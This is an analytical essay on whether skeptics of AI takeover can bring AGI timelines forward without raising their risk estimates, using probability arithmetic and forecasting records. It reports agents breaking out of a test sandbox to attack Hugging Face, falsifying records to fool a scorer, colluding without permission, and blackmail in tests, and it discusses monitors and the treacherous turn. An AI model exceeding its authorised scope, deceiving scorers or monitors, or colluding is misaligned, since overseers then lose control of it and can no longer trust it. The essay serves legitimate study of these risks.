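The argument is sound but limited, because takeover doesn't require a machine to invent its own goals. Russell's coffee robot also serves a goal that people gave it, and it disables the person at the switch to achieve that goal. Evidence that the agents obeyed therefore doesn't count against Russell. Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem*, by a scholar of technology law and ethics, says that only humans go rogue and blames the companies. But it traces the problem to software that pursues a fixed objective without stated limits, which is the diagnosis Russell gave in 2019.

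LeCun's "exactly" is also too strong. OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit particular practice programs, and several agents noted the difference between those programs and outside systems. One wrote that the task was to exploit the target, "not external HF", and paused. It went ahead after another agent posted permission that neither had any authority to give. So at least some of the agents had stated the limits of their task in their written reasoning, but those limits had too little effect on what they did.

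LeCun's explanation fits the other companies better. If a tester tells a model to break into a computer and mistakenly connects it to a real one, the tester is mostly at fault.

OpenAI concluded that the sandbox incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, and called it a "warning shot". The description may be sincere, but it also suits a company that sells very capable models. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* reports some scepticism about the shift in language.

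### Observations that would separate the two accounts

If bad sandboxes and vague instructions explain the incidents, better engineering should nearly end them, and more capable models should behave no worse. If the takeover argument is right about them, agents should keep exceeding their authority even when people state the limits clearly, and should do it more skilfully as they improve. The evidence so far is mixed.

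| Observation | If engineering is the problem | If the takeover argument is right | Evidence by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' response to limits they have noted | They stop | Some carry on | Some stopped, some carried on |
| Effect of normal safeguards | Almost complete | Partial, and weaker for abler models | More than a hundredfold reduction |
| Deception | Only where the task rewards it | Also aimed at the people in charge | Common towards the scorer, rare towards people |
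| Newer models | No worse | Harder to keep within scope | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within scope |
| Response to shutdown | None | Some resist | Little evidence either way |

LeCun's best evidence comes from a test that OpenAI repeated after the incident. When OpenAI used the software and standing instructions that it uses for ChatGPT, models tried to compromise infrastructure over 100 times less often. Since instructions and ordinary software changed the behaviour so much, it isn't a fixed urge.

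But a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. As a hypothetical example, if 600 of 1,200 agents would attempt a break-in without safeguards, six would still attempt one after the reduction. One may be enough if it can tell the others what it found, and companies run far more than 1,200 agents.

The deception row matters most for takeover, and the evidence on it favours the skeptics. The agents falsified records to get past a program, whereas a system that schemed against people would more likely falsify the records that people read. The two could be hard to tell apart, though, because developers increasingly use programs to monitor their models. An agent that learns to fool an automatic scorer has learned part of what it would need to fool an automatic monitor.

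METR wants outsiders to examine such questions after every serious incident. The Decoder reports that it would have investigators ask whether an agent actively deceived people, whether copies colluded, whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI has partly answered the last question for the Hugging Face incident. It found that, during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly probed parts of the system they weren't supposed to touch, and that training had rewarded this.

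### Reassuring evidence goes too

The case for discounting evidence from language models applies to reassuring evidence as well as alarming evidence. Many people feel calm about AI because today's chatbots are mostly polite, helpful and easy to correct. If language models won't lead to AGI, that behavior is as irrelevant as the Hugging Face attack.

If these experiments and incidents count as evidence, they most weaken the case made by optimists such as the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who argued in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* that the risk of human extinction from AI is about 1%. They point out that engineers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain, and can reset a model and run the same experiment on it thousands of times. They also argue that training will remove any secret plot, because the part of the network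 that holds the plot could be doing useful work instead. They add that parents and teachers have much cruder tools and still raise mostly decent adults.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, replies that evidence from language models is "worthless" if the most powerful future AI isn't one. He expects a machine that keeps learning as it works, as a person does. Experiments on it would start going out of date as soon as they ended, because the machine would keep changing. He adds that a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain doesn't necessarily erase it. He asked Belrose and Pope to promise to disown their essay if AI developed differently.

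Belrose refused, saying that their arguments need only a system whose inner workings developers can adjust directly, and that testers could let a machine learn for a while and see how it changed. This is a fair answer for much of the essay, since most of the likely replacements for language models are also neural networks. It is less convincing for repeatable experiments. Kelly, among others, expects the next big advance to be continuous learning, which would make tests on a freshly reset copy less informative about the machine people are using.

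The Hugging Face incident also weakens the argument about secret plots, even for language models. Training removes tendencies that waste the network's capacity, but it strengthens tendencies that raise the score, and cheating sometimes raised it.

In the example with a 5% starting risk, suppose that years of good behaviour by language models would cut the odds of takeover to a third if AGI resembles them. Someone who thinks a resemblance is 80% likely would lower their estimate to 2.4%, while someone who thinks it is 10% likely would lower theirs only to 4.7%. People who discount evidence from language models therefore stay close to their starting estimate, whether the evidence is reassuring or alarming. A skeptic who discounts it may still start at 0.1%, but the good behaviour of chatbots can't be the reason for that low figure.

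Pessimists also need to treat evidence consistently. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a critical reply to the essay, warns that first scientific theories often fail their first hard test, and that nobody can retrain a superintelligence after it has killed everyone. A pessimist who dismisses good behaviour in today's models on these grounds, but counts every incident as proof of danger, needs a reason to treat the two differently.

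Bostrom's treacherous turn is a legitimate reason to learn more from failures than from successes, because a dangerous system could fake good behaviour but a safe one would not break into another company. But this reasoning concerns systems of the same kind, so it doesn't justify applying the failures of language models to a machine with another design.

### What another design would inherit

Of these findings, the blackmail would probably transfer least to a machine that learned from video and robot arms instead of text. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who lie, threaten and scheme, and Summerfield and colleagues list this as one reason scheming is possible. A machine without that training would not have read those examples. It would also lack what language models learn about decency from writing, so its designers would have to supply that in some other way.

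More generally, the effects of training spread beyond the setting it was meant for. OpenAI believes that training some agents to work in teams led others to begin cooperating without permission. Any machine that learns on some tasks and works on others can surprise its makers in this way. LeCun's planner would avoid this problem in the cost functions that engineers write by hand, but not in its learned parts.

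The problem of badly chosen rewards would almost certainly transfer to other kinds of AI, because it caused trouble before language models mattered. OpenAI compares the Hugging Face agents to a program from about a decade ago that played a boat-racing game. The program earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled and hit the same few repeatedly without finishing the race. It didn't use language or imitate human writing. A planner of LeCun's kind would be just as vulnerable, since it acts to minimise whatever costs its designers wrote down. There is therefore little reason to discount evidence of this problem just because it comes from language models.

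Developers' habits don't depend on the architecture. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An internal team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the staff who dealt with it didn't understand the cause. They cleaned up the damage and resumed the tests. On many of its training runs, OpenAI already used software that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it didn't use it on these tests. The company says the monitoring it had by late August would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but by then it had used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

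LeCun is probably right that the incidents were preventable, but they happened at one of the richest and most closely watched AI companies. He can reply that his own company will be more careful, but he can't promise that for everyone who copies its design. Byrnes makes this point against Belrose and Pope, arguing that an easy technical solution wouldn't end the danger because some people won't use it. Some will want a machine that pursues profit or victory as hard as it can, and others will just want to see what happens.

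Gary Marcus, who has a low opinion of language models' intelligence, argues from the incidents that some AI agents should be recalled. After another incident at Anthropic, his *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026) compared agents to cars with defective brakes. His argument doesn't depend on a theory of AGI, so a skeptic about takeover could support the recall too.

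Some of the better news also comes from how developers respond to incidents. After the attack, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on models it planned to release, put its largest planned training run on hold, and made monitoring compulsory for its most capable models. Staff who receive the most serious kind of alert must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. LeCun's comparison with jet engines predicts this pattern, in which a failure does limited damage and engineers correct it. The corrections had not yet solved the problem, as OpenAI then found that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its limits, but it found this before release and held the model back.

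## Whether the date can move without the risk

Chollet now expects AGI around 2030 and has not said that a takeover has become more likely. Whether he can reasonably hold both views depends on how the two estimates combine and whether he reached them separately.

### Multiplying the two numbers

The chance of a takeover by a given year is roughly a product:

P(takeover by 2035) = P(AGI by 2035) × conditional risk

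Here the conditional risk is the chance that AI has taken over by 2035 if AGI has arrived by then. Suppose a skeptic's estimate for AGI by 2035 rises from 20% to 70%:

| P(AGI by 2035) | Total if conditional risk is 0.2% | Total if conditional risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04% | 2% |
| 70% | 0.14% | 7% |

The total grows by a factor of 3.5 in both columns. With a conditional risk of 0.2%, it rises from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 700, which a person could still call very unlikely. With a conditional risk of 10%, it rises from 1 in 50 to 1 in 14, which nobody should call unchanged. So a skeptic can shorten their timeline and still dismiss a takeover by 2035, but only if they put the conditional risk near zero.

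It was easier to keep a low estimate of takeover risk when AGI seemed distant. Someone who gave AGI by 2035 a 20% chance could keep their total estimate below 1% as long as they put the risk of takeover, given AGI by then, below 5%. If they now give AGI by 2035 a 70% chance, that limit falls to about 1.4%.

Grant-makers have treated the date of AGI and the risk from it as separate questions. In 2022 the Future Fund, which has since closed, offered $500,000 for analysis that changed its mind about either. It put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20%, and the chance of a catastrophe from losing control of AGI, if AGI came by 2070, at 15%. An essay could win by moving the first estimate down to 10% or up to 45%, or the second down to 7% or up to 35%. Open Philanthropy later ran a smaller contest with the same two questions.

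### By 2035, or ever

A skeptic who says "my view of the risk hasn't changed" may mean the risk that a takeover ever happens, rather than the risk by a particular date. Suppose someone is 95% sure that AGI will arrive eventually and thinks the conditional risk is 10% whenever it does. Their risk of a takeover ever happening is 9.5%, whether they expect AGI in 2035 or 2060. If they shorten their timeline, they can truthfully say that their overall estimate is the same, though a critic can correctly point out that the risk by 2035 has more than tripled.

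The risk of takeover by a given date also depends on how long after AGI's arrival a takeover would happen. If an eventual 10% risk were spread evenly over the following century, AGI in 2030 would bring only a 0.5% risk by 2035. A skeptic can therefore assign a tiny risk to the next decade, conditional on AGI, and quite a large one to the long run.

Some skeptics seem to think this way. In its 2023 debate between skeptics and concerned specialists, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450, although both groups expected powerful AI by 2100. If someone expects three or four centuries between the two events, AGI coming five years sooner makes little difference to them. The institute did not fully explain why skeptics expect such a long gap between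 powerful AI and displacement, and listed the question for further research. Anyone who relies on the gap needs a reason to expect it to last that long, and Chollet's bottlenecks are one possible reason.

An earlier date can even be good news. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligent AI could reduce other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, so delaying it leaves people exposed to them for longer. Suppose these dangers add up to 0.1% a year and safe AI would end them. Getting it twenty years sooner would then avoid a risk of about 2%. That would outweigh the added danger if the hurry raised the conditional risk from 0.2% to 0.4%, but not if it raised it from 10% to 20%. McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with everything else. People who accept this arithmetic can therefore disagree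 about whether an earlier date is good, and a skeptic who puts the conditional risk near zero has some reason to welcome it.

### A general factor of doom

People who expect AGI sooner often seem to think it is riskier. Heninger (2022), then at AI Impacts, suspects in *Against a General Factor of Doom* that mood explains some of this pattern. He had read a survey in which the climate experts who expected the worst damage were also the most opposed to deliberately cooling the planet. He thought this was backwards, since people who expect disaster should be more willing to consider extra remedies. He guessed that the experts first decided how doomed we are and then answered each question to match.

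He listed nine questions about AI, including how soon AGI will arrive, how fast it will improve afterwards, how hard it is to teach a machine values and how hard it is to enforce rules on research. He thinks people should answer each one independently before estimating the probability of disaster. In a footnote he suggests picking a gloomy or cheerful answer to each question at random and trying to write a plausible future that fits. The 512 possible combinations include ones where AGI comes soon and most other things go well, and a plausible future like that isn't hard to write.

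Heninger also spot-checked the 2022 AI Impacts survey. In one comparison, respondents' estimates of the chance of extinction through loss of control did not look correlated with their estimates of the chance of human-level AI within ten years. He drew few conclusions from this because the respondents were machine learning researchers who might not have a detailed model of the subject.

In the comments under Heninger's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the date, the speed of later progress and the danger should go together. Less time before AGI means less time to prepare, react and correct mistakes, and he was surprised that people's answers weren't more correlated. Another commenter, Richard Korzekwa, agreed only in part. The belief that researchers will stumble into AGI with little warning does make people pessimistic about dates, speed and safety. But it doesn't explain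 why the same people are sure that governments would learn nothing from a serious accident, which is a belief about institutions that a new AGI date should barely affect.

Korzekwa's distinction is useful, because some of the conditional risk depends on the date and some doesn't.

### Less time to prepare

Suppose the earlier date leaves researchers and governments half as ready, and the conditional risk rises from 10% to 20%. The total risk for 2035 becomes 70% × 20%, or 14%, seven times the original 2%. The earlier date accounts for a factor of 3.5 and the lost preparation for a factor of two.

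The conditional risk can rise even if a person's estimate for each scenario stays the same. Say someone puts it at 20% if AGI arrives before 2040 and 10% if it arrives later. With a 30% chance of an early arrival, the average is 13%. With a 70% chance, it is 17%. People who quote a single conditional risk have averaged over arrival dates, often without noticing, so a new timeline should change the figure. Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel reason this way, since their median estimate for a catastrophe this century was much higher in the scenario with rapid progress.

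One reply open to a skeptic is that doubling a very small number leaves a very small number, so at 0.2% the total reaches only 0.28%. This is correct, but a skeptic who makes this reply is assuming the low starting figure, not defending it.

A more interesting reply is that years are a poor measure of preparation. McAleese notes that safety research on current machine learning methods is more likely to be useful if AGI comes soon, because AGI will then probably resemble current systems. Suppose 30% of safety work would apply to AGI if it were ten years away, and 80% if it were five years away. The longer timeline would yield three years of useful work and the shorter one four. In 2024 Chollet told Carroll something similar, predicting that real progress on handling AGI would come once people began to have it. LeCun can't use this reply so easily, because he expects AGI to have a design unlike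 today's systems.

The skeptic can also argue that if companies reach AGI sooner because they spent more, some of that money and talent will have gone into safety. This argument holds only if safety work grows as fast as the rest of AI development, which competition between companies discourages.

Heninger attributes a final argument to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. If AI speeds up research gradually and well before it reaches human level, AGI arrives sooner, but a long run of increasingly capable systems comes first. An early date could then go with a gentler transition. Kokotajlo accepted that this effect exists but thought it too weak to outweigh the reasons why early AGI would be followed by faster progress. Settling this takes evidence on the feedback loop in AI research rather than arithmetic. So far the loop is weak, which favours the skeptics a little.

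### When one theory supported both

A skeptic may base both a late date for AGI and a low estimate of takeover risk on the same theory of intelligence. If the date turns out wrong because the theory was wrong, the low risk estimate loses its support too, even without any new argument about risk.

Suppose a skeptic is 80% confident in a theory by which AGI is remote and machines stay harmless. If the theory is right, the conditional risk is 0.2%, and if it is wrong, the risk is 10%. The average is

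0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.16%

Now systems appear that were four times as likely if the theory was wrong. The skeptic's odds on the theory fall from 4 to 1 to even, and the conditional risk becomes

0.5 × 0.2% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.1%

The total for 2035 rises from about 0.4% (20% × 2.16%) to about 3.6% (70% × 5.1%). A skeptic who updated only the date would have reached about 1.5% (70% × 2.16%).

Whether this applies depends on which part of the theory failed. *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling*, a sympathetic forum post about Chollet's 2024 interview with Patel, borrows the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's distinction between a theory's core and the auxiliary assumptions around it. The post's author thought that when language models passed ordinary tests but failed ARC, this undermined the assumption that ordinary tests measure progress towards AGI, but not the core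 claim that current methods won't scale to AGI.

The same distinction helps justify Chollet's own revision. His core claim is that intelligence means learning new skills efficiently. He also assumed that the industry would be slow to build systems that could do this. Companies built them sooner than he expected, which disproved that assumption but not his core claim. This is more than an excuse he found afterwards, because he had named the missing ability before OpenAI released a model with it. If someone had told him in 2023 that leading models would adapt to new puzzles by the end of 2024, he would probably have given an earlier date without changing his theory.

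Lakatos also warned that a defender can protect any core claim forever by giving up one auxiliary assumption after another. A theory is in trouble when it stops predicting anything new and only explains what has already happened. Chollet's record of making new predictions is decent so far, though in less than five months his foundation's prediction about what reasoning models couldn't do could be defended only by reading it narrowly.

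A skeptic can reply that investment or a new technique explains the earlier date, and in Chollet's case that reply mostly holds. But both developments may also have raised the risk of takeover if AGI is built, without changing anyone's theory of intelligence. The companies that invested want agents that act on their own for hours, because customers pay for them, while Chollet's reassurance depends on people not building machines with too much autonomy. The new technique relied heavily on rewarding models for correct answers, which Byrnes considers less safe than imitating people.

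People also misuse the connection in the opposite direction. The same forum post argues that if Chollet is right about language models, that is strong evidence against making AI safety an overwhelming priority, since nobody would know what AGI would look like or how to prepare for it. Byrnes answered in the comments with an allegory in which very capable aliens are almost certain to reach Earth some day, but nobody knows when and hardly anybody is preparing. A scientist announces that some dots in the sky are the aliens, arriving within ten years, and everyone takes an interest. Then the dots turn out to be meteors. Byrnes's point is that people are now back where they were before the announcement, with the aliens still on their way.

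The post's author replied that we don't know any aliens are coming, and that a confirmed sighting would make them a primary concern. That position was consistent in 2024. But Chollet now expects AGI in a few years, so readers who were reassured by his timeline should be less reassured now, whatever he thinks of the risk himself.

Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, complains that people constantly confuse the claim "AI may kill everyone" with the further claim "and that AI will be a language model". He cites blogger Sarah Constantin's essay "Why I am not an AI doomer". She accepted that AGI is possible, that by default it would kill everyone, and that making a machine value human life is hard or perhaps impossible. She rejected only the claim that this would happen soon, through bigger language models. Byrnes thinks she should have chosen another title. Constantin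 was calm only because she expected AGI to come later, so an earlier date would alarm anyone who shares her other premises.

Byrnes holds the reverse combination of views and thinks the danger from AI that isn't a language model is high. In a June 2026 update, he compared language models to chess engines, which keep improving at chess but will never take over the world.

### After a missed forecast

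Chollet may have shortened his timeline by more than his own account suggests. In a comment under the forum post, Byrnes reported that Chollet expected AGI between 2038 and 2048. Moving from that range to 2030 is a shift of 8 to 18 years, whereas "ten years to five" sounds like a shift of five. Byrnes didn't say when Chollet gave that range, so Chollet may have held an intermediate estimate before moving to 2030.

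Someone who misjudged how fast AI would progress should trust their other opinions about AI a little less. For a very low estimate, a little less trust makes a big difference. Suppose a skeptic puts the conditional risk at 0.2%, then admits a 10% chance that their judgement on this subject is unreliable, in which case they would fall back on 10%. The new estimate is

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.18%

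The new estimate is six times the old one. An estimate of 10% would barely change after the same admission, because it has room for error in both directions.

There is some data on how badly careful forecasters missed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 specialists and superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that they had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

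| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), AI specialists gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. The superforecasters were also more surprised by AI progress, but that alone does not prove they were wrong about the risk.

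The tournament's results don't support that. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers against their estimates of long-term risk, and found that every correlation was close to zero. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. Neither group underestimated change everywhere, since both greatly overestimated progress on cheap green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Two crude rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, did at least as well as individual forecasters. This gives skeptics some support, because it suggests that predicting against upheaval usually works.

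These 38 questions are weak evidence for either side, though. Most weren't about AI, and a person's skill at predicting hydrogen prices doesn't tell us much about whether they understand machines with bad goals. A correlation of zero doesn't vindicate the skeptics either, since it leaves neither side with a track record to rely on. Hinton, who is on the worried side, was more wrong about radiologists than Chollet was in his own forecast.

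One argument for trusting the skeptics has weakened somewhat. A commenter on the institute's 2023 debate argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade clever people with a good forecasting record is a very strong sign that it isn't good enough. This was reasonable when their record looked good on every subject, but on AI it now includes giving a 2.3% chance to something that happened. Those forecasters also put only a 1% chance on Bostrom affirming by 2030 that AGI exists. Chollet disagrees with them about the date but remains close to them on the danger.

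### The premises, one by one

Each skeptic's case for separating the AGI date from takeover risk is only as strong as the premises that never depended on the date. Kelly gave no date, so for him the third column refers to his reasons for doubting that human-level AI was near, or that the idea made sense.

| Skeptic | Premise for low risk | Also behind the old date? | Condition in late 2026 | Weight it carries now |
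|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Machines have no goals unless engineers add them | No | Stands, but companies sell agents that pursue goals | Most |
| Chollet | Self-improvement meets bottlenecks | Partly | Stands so far | Some |
| Chollet | One AI can't outdo a civilisation | Partly | Weaker, since developers run many copies | Little |
| Chollet | Nothing available leads to AGI, so planning is pointless | Yes | Fails on his own new date | None |
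| LeCun | Intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate | No | Stands, but leaves Russell's coffee robot unanswered | Some |
| LeCun | Engineers can hard-wire safe objectives | No, but his design must come first | Untested at high capability | Most |
| LeCun | Language models won't reach human level | Yes | Weaker | Much |
| LeCun | Progress is gradual, so there is time for repairs | Yes | Mixed | Much |
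| Kelly | Intelligence has many dimensions | Yes | Stands in its modest form | Some |
| Kelly | No mind can be general-purpose | Yes | Doubtful, given what he now says about language models | Little |
| Kelly | Only something like brain tissue can closely imitate human thought | Yes | He seems to have dropped it | None |
| Kelly | Progress has to wait for slow experiments and adoption | Yes | Stands for science, less so for hacking or persuasion | Most |

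Chollet has the strongest position, because his claim that intelligence is a tool never depended on when AGI would arrive. He can change his date without contradicting it.

His low estimate now depends almost entirely on the premise about goals, however. If the conditional risk is practically zero when he is right about goals and 10% when he is wrong, he has to be 98% sure he is right to get a conditional risk of 0.2%. If he is 90% sure, the conditional risk is 1%, and the total for 2035 is 0.7%. That is still low, but it is five times the 0.14% in the skeptic's column above.

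Being right about goals may not bring the risk to zero either. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster with many doubts about the case for AI doom, says it isn't clear to him whether disaster requires a long series of things to go wrong or could happen in many separate ways, as the case's proponents argue. Multiplying the probabilities in a long series gives a tiny number, while the probabilities of separate routes add up. Chollet's premise rules out a machine developing ambitions by itself, but people could still give it a careless instruction or deliberately build it to act alone. If each of those had a 1% chance of leading to disaster, the conditional risk would be about 2% even if his premise were true.

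LeCun's estimate of takeover risk depends on his timeline more than it first appears. His guardrails protect people only if his kind of machine reaches human level before language models do. He also expects gradual progress to leave time for repairs, but a sudden advance would shorten his timeline and remove that time. LeCun hasn't clearly moved his date, so he has no inconsistency to explain. But it would be harder for him than it was for Chollet to shorten his timeline without raising his estimate of the risk.

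Kelly never had a date for AGI, and almost everything he says about risk also bears on how soon machines could match us. The main exception is his argument that experiments and institutions take time, which would weaken if the sudden jump he expects from continuous learning came soon.

### A low probability and no concern

Kelly puts the chance of an AI singularity above zero and wants some preparation for it. LeCun told *Fortune* that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. That is a stronger claim than saying the probability is low, and multiplying two probabilities doesn't establish it without a further step.

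In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher complains that people who confidently dismiss AI risk usually leave unclear whether they think there is no risk worth mentioning or think there is one that people should ignore. The philosopher finds both positions unreasonable, and starts a deliberately minimal argument by claiming that superintelligence is a matter of time and that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away. On this view, reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years.

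A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety*, where the same argument appears, objected that there are many possible decades, so each should get only a very small probability. Chollet can no longer raise this objection about AGI because he has named the decade, but he could still raise it about superintelligence, which he expects to take longer.

Someone who accepts a small risk can have decent reasons for not acting on it. The remedies may do more harm than the danger, as LeCun believes about restrictions on open models. Or the money may do more good elsewhere, as the forum post about Chollet's interview roughly argues when it weighs AI safety against helping people and animals now. A person can make these arguments about priorities while being somewhat worried. In the 2023 debate, the median skeptic's estimate was 0.12%, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that many skeptics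 considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

Another problem with a literal zero is that no evidence can change it. Odds of zero multiplied by any number are still zero, so someone who really held that view wouldn't raise their estimate if 700 agents broke into another company, or even 7,000. LeCun presumably doesn't hold it. In 2019 he told Russell that their remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a dangerous system whose objective people couldn't change, and he would have no reason to argue about the size of a risk he thought was impossible.
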